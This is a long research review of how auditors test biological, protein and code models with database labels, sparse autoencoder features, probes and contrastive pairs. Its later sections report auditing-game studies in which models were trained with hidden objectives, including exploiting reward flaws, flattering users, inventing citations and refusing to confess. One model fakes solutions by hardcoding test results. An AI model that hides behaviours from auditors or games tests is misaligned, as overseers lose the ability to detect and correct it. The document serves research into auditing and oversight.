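Most audits of biological models use public databases instead of interviews with experts. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by process or pathway, STRING records interactions between proteins, and TRRUST lists transcription factors with their target genes. SwissProt marks functional sites in proteins, such as metal-binding sites. An auditor can get thousands of cues from these sources without taking up any expert's time.

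The databases omit whatever nobody has studied. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 a leading collection of short protein motifs contained only about 350. Gaps like this can make it hard to interpret the features an auditor most wants to understand. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) looked for features of the co-folding model Boltz-2 that predicted its estimates of how tightly a protein binds a small molecule. Most of the top features were active on the small molecule, and the researchers could not say what these features represented because few annotations exist for such molecules.

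Databases also omit experts' tacit judgment about evidence. An entry may record a paper's finding that a factor regulates a gene, but an experienced biologist would also consider whether the method was reliable and whether the result would hold in another type of cell. An auditor can ask experts to review only the entries that a test depends on, which takes far less time than building the list from scratch.

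### Pathways without regulation

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined two models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells. Each model takes a list of the genes active in one cell and learns by predicting some of them from the others. Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. These totals mostly reflect the size of the SAEs. Geneformer has 18 layers, and each layer's SAE had room for 4,608 features, so the maximum was 82,944.

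To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked whether more of them belonged to a known group than expected by chance. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in the five gene databases. One feature's top genes included MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, which identified it as a cell-division feature.

Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-labelled Geneformer features one at a time. Typically, the output changed 2.36 times as much for the genes in the feature's labelled group as for other genes. Some of this difference follows from the method, because a feature gets its label from the genes where it is most active, and removing it affects those genes most directly. In scGPT the ratio was only 0.98, perhaps because Kendiukhov had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

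The test of regulation used cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene with CRISPR interference, which blocks a chosen gene without cutting the DNA. Kendiukhov chose 100 such genes, including 48 transcription factors listed in TRRUST, and ran 20 cells for each through Geneformer. For each factor, Kendiukhov checked whether the features that responded were those for its known targets.

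| Test of Geneformer's features | Result |
|---|---|
| Top genes match a database entry | 43,241 of 82,525 features |
| Removal affects the labelled genes more than twice as much as others | 30 of 50 features |
| At least one feature responds when a gene is turned down | 92 of 100 genes |
| The responding features match the factor's known targets | 3 of 48 factors |
| The same test with an SAE trained on several tissues | 5 of 48 factors |

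A feature for cell division can do well on the first three tests without containing any information about regulation. Its genes are active together, so they match a pathway. Removing the feature changes the output for those genes, and the feature responds to any change that slows division. It fails only when the auditor asks which genes a particular factor controls.

The results also show that "cause" in such an audit can refer to an effect within the model or an effect within a cell. Removing a feature can show that it causes a change in the model's output, but the feature may still represent only an association between genes. The same caution applies to *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a companion paper that traces how features affect one another across layers. When one feature affects another in the model, the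 genes they represent may have no such effect in a cell.

### Whether the model, the autoencoder or the test is at fault

Kendiukhov blames the model rather than the SAE's training data. The first SAE was trained only on K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, which might have been too uniform to reveal features for many transcription factors. Half of the second SAE's training data therefore came from immune, kidney and lung cells, but the result barely improved.

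This control rules out only one way the SAE could be at fault. The second SAE had the same size and design as the first, and SAEs can miss rare concepts that a model does represent. An auditor could bypass the SAE by training a probe on Geneformer's activations to distinguish a factor's targets from other genes equally active in the same cells. If the probe succeeded on factors it wasn't trained on, the SAE would be more likely to be at fault.

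Flaws in the test may also explain the result. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each gene that was turned down, leaving about 50 top genes to search for the factor's targets. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some of those it lists may not respond in leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov also does not report whether the known targets changed in the 20 cells' own measurements, and if they did not, no model could have passed.

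Geneformer also had little need to use knowledge of regulation in this task. Its input came from cells in which the gene had already been turned down, so the data already included the consequences. Having the model predict those consequences from an untreated cell would be a more direct test.

The rise from three factors to five means little, because no factor passed both times. MAX, PHB2 and SRF passed with the first SAE, and ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, NFRKB and RBMX passed with the second. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by chance alone, two or three of the 48 would pass on average.

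Kendiukhov reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of the models' attention weights, which control how much each gene's position draws on the others. The two studies together are good evidence that a match with a pathway database does not show that a model has learned how genes regulate each other. They are weaker evidence that Geneformer has not learned this. The gene-perturbation test did not cover scGPT.

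### Testing a model on a network with known links

It is easier to tell what is at fault if the auditor knows every regulatory link. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and a network they had specified themselves. If the matrix *A* holds the strength of every link and the vector *γ* describes the change made to one gene, then

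direct effects = *Aγ*

total effects = −*A*⁻¹*γ*

The second formula gives the change after the cell has settled, including effects that pass through other genes.

The researchers trained a version of scGPT on these cells and combined it with a second network that predicts how cells respond when a gene changes. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from an output and scores each input by how much it supported or opposed that output. One set of scores, based on the altered gene's activity in the untreated cell, identified that gene's direct targets somewhat better than chance, but did not show whether the gene raised or lowered their activity. The changes measured in the simulated cells matched the true regulatory network much more closely than any of the model's scores did. The data therefore contained information about regulation that the model had only partly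 captured.

The researchers also imitated an auditor with an incomplete database. For each altered gene, they looked only at the six genes that changed most and noted which were direct targets. The model's scores identified these targets more often than randomly chosen genes, and did worse when the researchers mixed up which gene had been altered. However, the scores did no better on the true network than on randomly rewired ones in which every gene kept the same number of links. They tended to be higher for genes that change a lot, and did not distinguish direct targets from the rest. An auditor who made only the first two comparisons might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned the network.

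With real cells, an auditor could test a model on pairs of genes that are equally strongly associated with a factor, but only one of which changes when the factor is turned down. A model that has learned only association should treat both genes alike. If it distinguishes them for new factors, it has learned more than association, though what it has learned may be about indirect effects.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also studied how models identify cell types. Biologists identify them by marker genes, which are characteristic of particular types. The genes with the highest relevance scores matched the known markers much better than the most active genes did. For subtypes of blood cells, the match was closer when the model identified the subtype correctly. But markers often mattered only in combination with other genes. Two related kinds of immune cell share the markers CCL5 and GZMA, and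 such shared markers had scores near zero once the researchers excluded their interactions with other genes. An auditor who tested each marker separately could wrongly conclude that the model did not use them.

One of the models, Cell2Sentence, is a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active first. Relevance was concentrated near the start of the list. The model may simply favour early words, or it may be using the most active genes because they are informative. Shuffling the list would not distinguish between these explanations, because the order records how active the genes are relative to each other, so a shuffled list describes a different cell.

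### Matching protein features to known sites

Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, and researchers label their features by comparing them with annotated sites. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found up to 2,548 features per layer in the model ESM-2 that corresponded to as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. A common measure of such a match combines precision *P*, the share of a feature's active positions that have the annotation, with recall *R*, the share of annotated positions where the feature is active:

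F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a feature is active on ten amino acids, and eight of them are among the 16 annotated zinc-binding sites in the data. Then precision (*P*) is 0.8, recall (*R*) is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. If the other two also bind zinc but nobody has recorded it, they are wrongly counted as false positives, which lowers the feature's score.

A high score can also come from family resemblance, the shortcut that co-folding models seem to have used for ATP. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract features from ESM-2 and found many specific to one protein family. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of bacterial enzymes, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. If an auditor labelled it "helix" after seeing only beta-lactamases,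 the label would not hold for other proteins. In a blinded comparison, human experts judged roughly 80% of the SAE's features interpretable, a far higher share than for the model's individual neurons.

Testing a feature on new data can show that its label holds only in some cases. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model.

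Some researchers build database knowledge into the SAE instead of comparing the two afterwards. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for known concepts and trains them on annotated proteins, using expert-curated relations such as "is a" and "part of". This produces clearer labels, but the reserved features then resemble probes. They can show that a concept is readable from the activations, but not that an SAE would have learned the concept without this supervision.

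### When a language model writes the labels

An SAE for ESMC, a newer protein model, has 16,384 features, far more than a few biologists could examine carefully, so its developers had language models describe them. GPT-5 agents studied the proteins that activated each feature most, proposed a description and checked it on proteins they had not yet seen (Yoo, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*). The resulting labels include 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 binding sites for other molecules and 1,189 catalytic functions (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*).

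Language models can describe features that fit no database category, which simple matching cannot do. However, the agents used SwissProt's annotations both to write and to check the descriptions, so the check cannot reveal what SwissProt omits. A biologist might also know that an annotation rests on poor evidence, or recognise a pattern from unpublished work. Feature splitting affects the labels too. In an example from Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, a larger SAE might replace one feature for all metal-binding sites with separate ones for zinc, iron-sulphur and calcium.

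Jedryszek and Crook checked the labels on Boltz-1's features without human judges by turning each label into a prediction. One label linked a feature to a histidine in a three-amino-acid motif found in kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate to other molecules. They compared histidines only with other histidines, so a feature that merely recognised the amino acid would not pass. The feature was 114 times as concentrated on the motif's histidine as on histidines in general, but it detected only nine of the motif's 23 occurrences. The label correctly described where the feature was active, but an auditor who used the feature to find the motif would have missed most cases. The test also does not show whether the protein model uses the feature.

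Useful predictions do not settle that question either. Hu and colleagues used a classifier to assign 974 enzymes to 161 classes from ESMC's features. It was right 78.9% of the time when given only which features were active, and 85.6% when also given the strength of each feature. BLASTp, a standard tool that looks for similar known proteins, scored 80.5%. The features evidently carry information about what enzymes do, but the classifier could be recognizing protein families rather than the chemistry that the labels describe.

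The researchers also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes and still need to be tested experimentally. They selected these by searching existing domain annotations for keywords, not by using ESMC's features. Laboratory experiments on these proteins would therefore test the features only if the researchers first recorded what the features predicted for each protein.

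### Scenarios for different kinds of model

Models that answer biology questions in words need different scenarios from models trained on sequences or cells:

| Model | What the auditor changes | Shortcut to rule out | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One reported result in a description of an experiment | Recall of facts about well-known genes | Biologists who read the same description |
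| Protein model | Amino acids at a working site | Resemblance to a known family | Physical simulation or a laboratory measurement |
| Single-cell model | Which gene researchers turned down in the measured cells | Association or a general change in the cell | The measured response, compared with untreated cells |

An auditor can use a contrastive pair to test whether a language model distinguishes association from regulation. In both versions of an invented example, the activity of two genes rises and falls together across 200 tissue samples. In one version, silencing the first gene halves the activity of the second, and in the other it has no effect. Only the first version supports the claim that the first gene influences the second. A further version could report that the effect disappears when a third gene is missing, which would suggest that the influence passes through that gene. Little-studied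 genes are best for these tests, because a model may answer from memorized facts about famous ones. Experts can also red-team a language model by arguing with its answers, which they cannot do with a model that outputs only numbers.

An auditor has less freedom to write scenarios for a single-cell model. Setting one gene's activity to zero in the input and leaving the rest unchanged may describe a cell that could not exist, because a real cell would have adjusted the activity of its other genes. The model's response to such an input is hard to interpret, so measured cells are safer, though they limit the auditor to changes that someone has already made in a laboratory.

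## Testing code models for what a program does

An auditor of a code model can change almost any part of a program and run it to see what happens. Biologists need a laboratory for that, and in law nobody can rerun a trial with one fact changed. Software is the easiest of the three fields to build scenarios in, because running a program usually shows the correct answer within seconds. In the database example, the auditor could type a command into the search box and see whether the database runs it.

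Single faults are also easy to plant. A short script can swap a plus for a minus or delete a line, run the program's tests, and keep the altered version only if it fails. The original and altered programs form a contrastive pair that differs only in the fault. However, this method counts a program as correct if it passes its tests, a definition that experienced engineers often dispute.

### What reviewers notice that tests miss

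A contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a way to leave certain extra fields out of saved data. The code worked as intended, but a reviewer noticed that it changed a public format, which would break other people's programs, and recommended adding a parameter instead. Both designs would have passed a test of the requested feature.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected objections like this from reviews of open-source projects and used language models to build 303 repair tasks around them. Each task has one test for the requested behaviour and another for the reviewer's requirement. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first test, but 221 (34%) failed the second, even though the instructions had stated the requirement.

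Review comments resemble answers from a critical decision interview, because an expert reacts to a particular case and often says what would make it acceptable. An auditor can therefore search old reviews for cues before interviewing anyone. As with red-teaming, the drawback is that reviewers seldom comment on what is already fine. The researchers discarded comments about naming and documentation, and any too vague to test, so the 34% leaves out much of what reviewers care about. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions among the faults that code can have even when it passes its tests.

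Test results can also be wrong about whether a program works. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 proposed changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Seven changes had failed only because a test required a detail that the task didn't mention, such as the name of a helper function, and an eighth had failed because of a broken test. Three others had passed but gave wrong results on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

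Correcting such errors takes a lot of expert time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, and the project discarded 89 of them. When one engineer reworded a task, a second who had seen neither the original nor the official solution wrote a program from the new wording. The project kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. An auditor can use the same check to find unstated assumptions in a scenario.

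### A signal that may track correctness or authorship

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked in models' activations for a signal that a program is correct. They studied four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each task, they paired the benchmark's official solution with a failing program written by another language model, then used the pairs to calculate a direction in the activations that separated correct programs from failing ones. For each new task, they scored four programs along this direction and picked the one that scored highest.

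Using the direction to choose a program gave the correct one 50–56% of the time on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use outside software libraries, and 41–61% of the time on the shorter puzzles of HumanEval. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The direction also did better than asking the models how confident they were in each program.

However, the correct program was always the official solution, and language models had written all the wrong ones, so a direction that detected authorship would also have scored well. The official solutions do seem to have stood out. When the researchers picked the program to which each model assigned the highest probability, they got the correct one only 5–6% of the time on BigCodeBench, far below chance.

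Another of their tests avoids this problem. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers used the direction to choose one. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct:

| Model | HumanEval, random choice | HumanEval, direction | BigCodeBench, random choice | BigCodeBench, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 85.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
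| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 63.6% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

With authorship held constant, the direction helped one model a lot, hurt another, and did slightly worse than chance for all four models on BigCodeBench. Each BigCodeBench difference amounts to only a few tasks, because the researchers had selected tasks that three larger models failed. Directions calculated from other data sometimes did better, but few differences between methods were statistically significant.

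### Planted faults and real mistakes

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much a model's internal signal of code correctness depends on how it is extracted. They tried 576 configurations, varying the formula for the direction that represents correctness, the position of the activations, the wording of the prompt, the training data, the benchmark and the model. The difference of means was consistently the best formula, but no other factor had a consistently best option. Averaging the activations over the whole program generally worked best on BigCodeBench, where the best configuration scored 71–77%, but using only the last position worked better on HumanEval. An auditor who tried a single configuration could have found a strong signal or almost none.

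They then tried to improve the direction with cleaner training pairs. They planted 20 kinds of fault in the official solutions, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, changing a 5 to a 6 or removing a `not`, and kept the versions that failed the tests. These are the average results, with approximate figures for guessing:

| Benchmark | Trained on planted faults, tested on new planted faults | Trained on planted faults, tested on real candidates | Trained on real failures, tested on real candidates |
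|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction detected planted faults well but did not help choose among real candidate programs, partly because the best layer for planted faults was not the best for real candidates. Choosing the layer using real candidates raised the score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Adding versions of the faulty programs with the same faults but different names and structure made almost no difference.

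Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is different from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. Authorship complicates the comparison because it can raise the score of a direction trained on real failures, but mostly not that of one trained on planted faults. The 56.7% may therefore overstate how well the better direction detects errors.

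Another possible explanation is that planted faults make code look odd as well as wrong. A direction that detected oddness would separate the planted pairs, but on BigCodeBench it would count against the official solutions, to which the models also assigned low probability. That would explain a score below 25% and why scores fell less on HumanEval, where choosing the most probable program found the correct one 21–37% of the time. Neither study tested this.

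Planted faults are still a good way to test whether a model responds to one particular fault. They are a poor substitute for natural errors when the auditor wants to detect wrong programs in general, and testing on more planted faults will not reveal this weakness. For that purpose, it is better to start with a program that a model got wrong. An engineer can make the smallest change that fixes it, which gives two nearly identical programs, one with a natural mistake and one without. Some mistakes will need a complete rewrite, so the auditor should report how many programs they left out for this reason.

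### Predicting success before the model writes any code

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on a small model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across 444 programming problems, the probe achieved an AUC of 0.881 in predicting whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone achieved an AUC of 0.657, and removing its effect from the activations lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.842.

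The probe cannot have read a property of the program, because there was no program yet. It may simply have detected how hard each problem was. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why an AUC like this cannot rule that out. The AUC compares successes with failures, and some of these comparisons may be between two attempts at the same problem. If λ is the share that are, then

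overall AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems)

With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the score measures only how well the probe ranks different problems. Bulut demonstrated the effect on mathematics problems. Predicting each attempt's success from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUC of 0.873, without using any information about the attempt itself. A probe on early activations scored 0.849 overall but only 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing.

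Evidence from coding also suggests that difficulty matters. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models and could read human difficulty ratings from the activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict success on the benchmark Di Cicco used. For three weaker models, the probes scored 0.81–0.91, but a classifier given only the words of the problem scored 0.83–0.86. For a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored only 0.67–0.71.

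Di Cicco's probe therefore probably mainly reflects how hard a problem is for that model. The probe could help an engineer decide which programs to check first, but it is not evidence that the model understands what its program does. Activations may carry more information once the model starts answering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.758 from activations after 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), among answers that had not yet stated a result. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.641. Some signal also remained when two answers to the same question were compared.

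When a test involves choosing among four programs for the same task, task difficulty can't explain the result, but who wrote the programs still could. Predicting success from the prompt rules out authorship but not difficulty. An auditor can rule out both by having one model attempt each task many times and comparing only attempts at the same task. The ten-program test did this, and its results were mixed.

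### Changing features to change the code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 2B for sparse autoencoder features related to success on simple Python problems. One feature, which they describe as a reliable error alarm, had an F1 of 0.821. About 70% of the model's programs were wrong, so flagging every program as wrong would give about the same F1 (0.82, from a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1). The feature's AUC was only about 0.6.

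They also intervened on features that were active mostly for correct programs or mostly for incorrect ones:

| Intervention | Effect | Side effect or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the "correct" feature | Fixed 4.0% of wrong programs | Broke 14.7% of correct programs |
| Remove the "correct" feature's direction from the model | Broke 83.6% of correct programs | Removing a control feature broke 19.0% |
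| Remove the "incorrect" feature's direction | Fixed 2.2% of wrong programs | Removing the control feature fixed 5.5% |

At the model's normal pass rate of 29.9%, strengthening the "correct" feature would fix about 28 programs in every 1,000 and break about 44. Strengthening the "incorrect" feature ten times as much made the model write "8" repeatedly.

The 83.6% figure shows that the model relies on the "correct" feature, but the feature may help it write code of any kind. Without the feature, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. Strengthening it made spaces, tabs and comments more likely. Some "legal" neurons may similarly have been needed to give any usable answer. The control feature came from the first layer and did not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. A better control would be a feature equally active whenever the model writes code, whether or not the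 code works.

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced which features contributed to the model's output for each line of a program. They represented these contributions as a network and trained a classifier to detect wrong lines from statistics such as the number of links. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 in Python, 0.68 in Java and 0.72 in C++. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53–0.62.

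GPT-4o had labelled the lines, and had been told to mark the first line that violated the task, and every line after it, as wrong. Lines labelled wrong therefore cluster towards the end of a program, so the classifier may partly have detected how far into the program the model was. The researchers did not compare it with a classifier that used only the line number.

The researchers give only one worked example of an intervention. It involves a binary search, which finds a place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between `low` and `high`. The model wrote `high = mid`, which can make the program run forever. When the researchers suppressed a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching", the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and the program worked. They mention other successes but give no success rate, no comparison with random features and no measure of side effects.

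An auditor could test this feature further with a crossed design, because `high = mid` is not always a mistake. It depends on whether `high` marks the last item in the range or the position just after it:

| How the program starts and loops | `high = mid - 1` | `high = mid` |
|---|---|---|
| `high` starts at the last item; loop while `low <= high` | Correct | Can run forever |
| `high` starts just after the last item; loop while `low < high` | Can return the wrong position | Correct |

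The auditor can run all four programs to confirm these answers, then give the model the beginning of a program of each kind and suppress the feature. If the feature caused a mistake about the loop, suppressing it should fix the first kind and leave the second unchanged. If suppressing it only makes `mid - 1` more likely, it will break programs of the second kind that the model would otherwise have written correctly.

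## Whether reading internals tells an auditor more than testing behaviour

An auditor who has good contrastive pairs may not need to look inside the model. For example, one version of the payment program has an ID that lets the bank ignore a repeated charge, and the other version doesn't. If a code model approves only the version with the ID, across many such pairs with varied names and wording, then its answer depends on the ID. Nothing in its activations could overturn that result. Whenever a probe's result conflicted with the model's behaviour, the auditor would go by the behaviour. The auditor would blame the probe if it failed to find the ID, and would conclude that the model doesn't use the ID if the probe found it but the model approved both versions.

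Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give this argument a mathematical form. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's answer *Y* to a new case *X*, and already has some of its earlier answers *D* and its own explanation *V*. A reading of the internals, *W*, can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already give. An auditor who can simply run the new case learns *Y* directly, which leaves nothing for *W* to add.

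That answers the question only for cases the auditor has thought of and can run. Experiments are needed to find out whether reading the model's internals helps with other cases.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In the original 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found it, and their techniques included analysing SAE features. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so later researchers used AI agents as auditors instead.

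In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale, planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through fictional documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

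The agent could always chat with the model. These are some of its success rates with and without an extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Model continues many answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

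The three best tools only question the model. They use up to 100 prompts at a time, written by a helper model. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

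On the models easiest to audit, the five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. When models had a behaviour planted through example conversations and then received the stronger training, no tool, including those that question the model, raised success by more than 2.1 points.

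Agents often failed to use evidence their tools had found, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its SAE features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and agents wasted effort on them.

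The comparison gave questioning an advantage, because an agent could give the three best tools a hint about what to explore, whereas the SAE features and activation-oracle descriptions came from 50 fixed prompts. In an expert-informed audit, the auditor would read activations on scenarios written for that audit. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of what it read.

### Predicting what an edit will change

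*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, finds the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flags something unexpected in the responses, then runs about 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judging step keeps only the investigations whose experiments support their conclusion.

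In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the function as returning numbers between `min` and `max`. This is wrong because the function adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. With `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%. With the original names, adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%, and showing the function without the surrounding code did not help. The investigator established that the parameter names caused the error without examining the model's activations.

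The researchers then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They turned each edit into a claim, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were also plausible, since they came from ideas the investigator had thought worth testing.

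A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. The question was whether the tools gave any uplift, which is the improvement a tool gives an auditor over working without it. The AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma were as follows:

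| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With autoencoder's descriptions | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried several changes to overturn this result, but none produced an improvement. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions read, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts, and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning. They also restored the claims that their quality filters had removed, such as those about vague causes or edits that changed several things.

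The autoencoder's descriptions changed the predictor's verdict on 10–16% of claims, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not, so overall accuracy changed little.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The predictor saw an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading every position in the conversation would have raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

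Without the link, a description can mislead. A user asked Gemma what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had got this right when it saw only the conversation.

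Another of the study's experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the outcomes of such edits. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model trained on the same data, although a model might be expected to know more about its own workings than an outsider does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, also reports that current tools give auditing agents no clear gains, but this is not independent support because the survey cites research led by Karvonen for it.

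### How far these results reach

Defenders of interpretability can rightly reply that planted behaviours differ from natural ones, but the difference often makes the tools look better than they would on natural behaviours. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word even when the prompt is unrelated to it, which makes the word easy to notice. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was already in the prompt, so a tool would be expected to find it whether or not it mattered.

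Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. An activation oracle still revealed the quirks far more often in some models than in others, averaging 41.1% for directly trained models but only 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers. Building the quirk into the model's original training, which is more realistic, also tended to make it harder to find.

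Planting can also hide a behaviour by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained some of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method. The more general ability a model regained, the easier its planted rule became to read with a tool that translates activations into likely words. So it is unclear whether *AuditBench* overstates or understates what tools would reveal about natural behaviours. This does not weaken the CHIVE result, which came from natural behaviours.

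A better reply is that CHIVE had to exclude interventions, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would obtain the answer directly, and one that could change the activations would come close to doing so. Its result therefore covers only tools that read activations. Gradients fall between reading and intervening, since they only estimate an intervention's effect.

Zhong and colleagues tested gradients on 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An agent saw ten random decisions and predicted others. Some of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

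| What the agent used | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and the best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions, with a program that searched for matching rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

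When the model explained itself truthfully, relying on its explanations worked best. Otherwise, the gradient method helped by about four points, and by about ten when the agent had seen only three decisions. The gradient method's scores mostly reflected which facts the rule used, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were present or revealed little.

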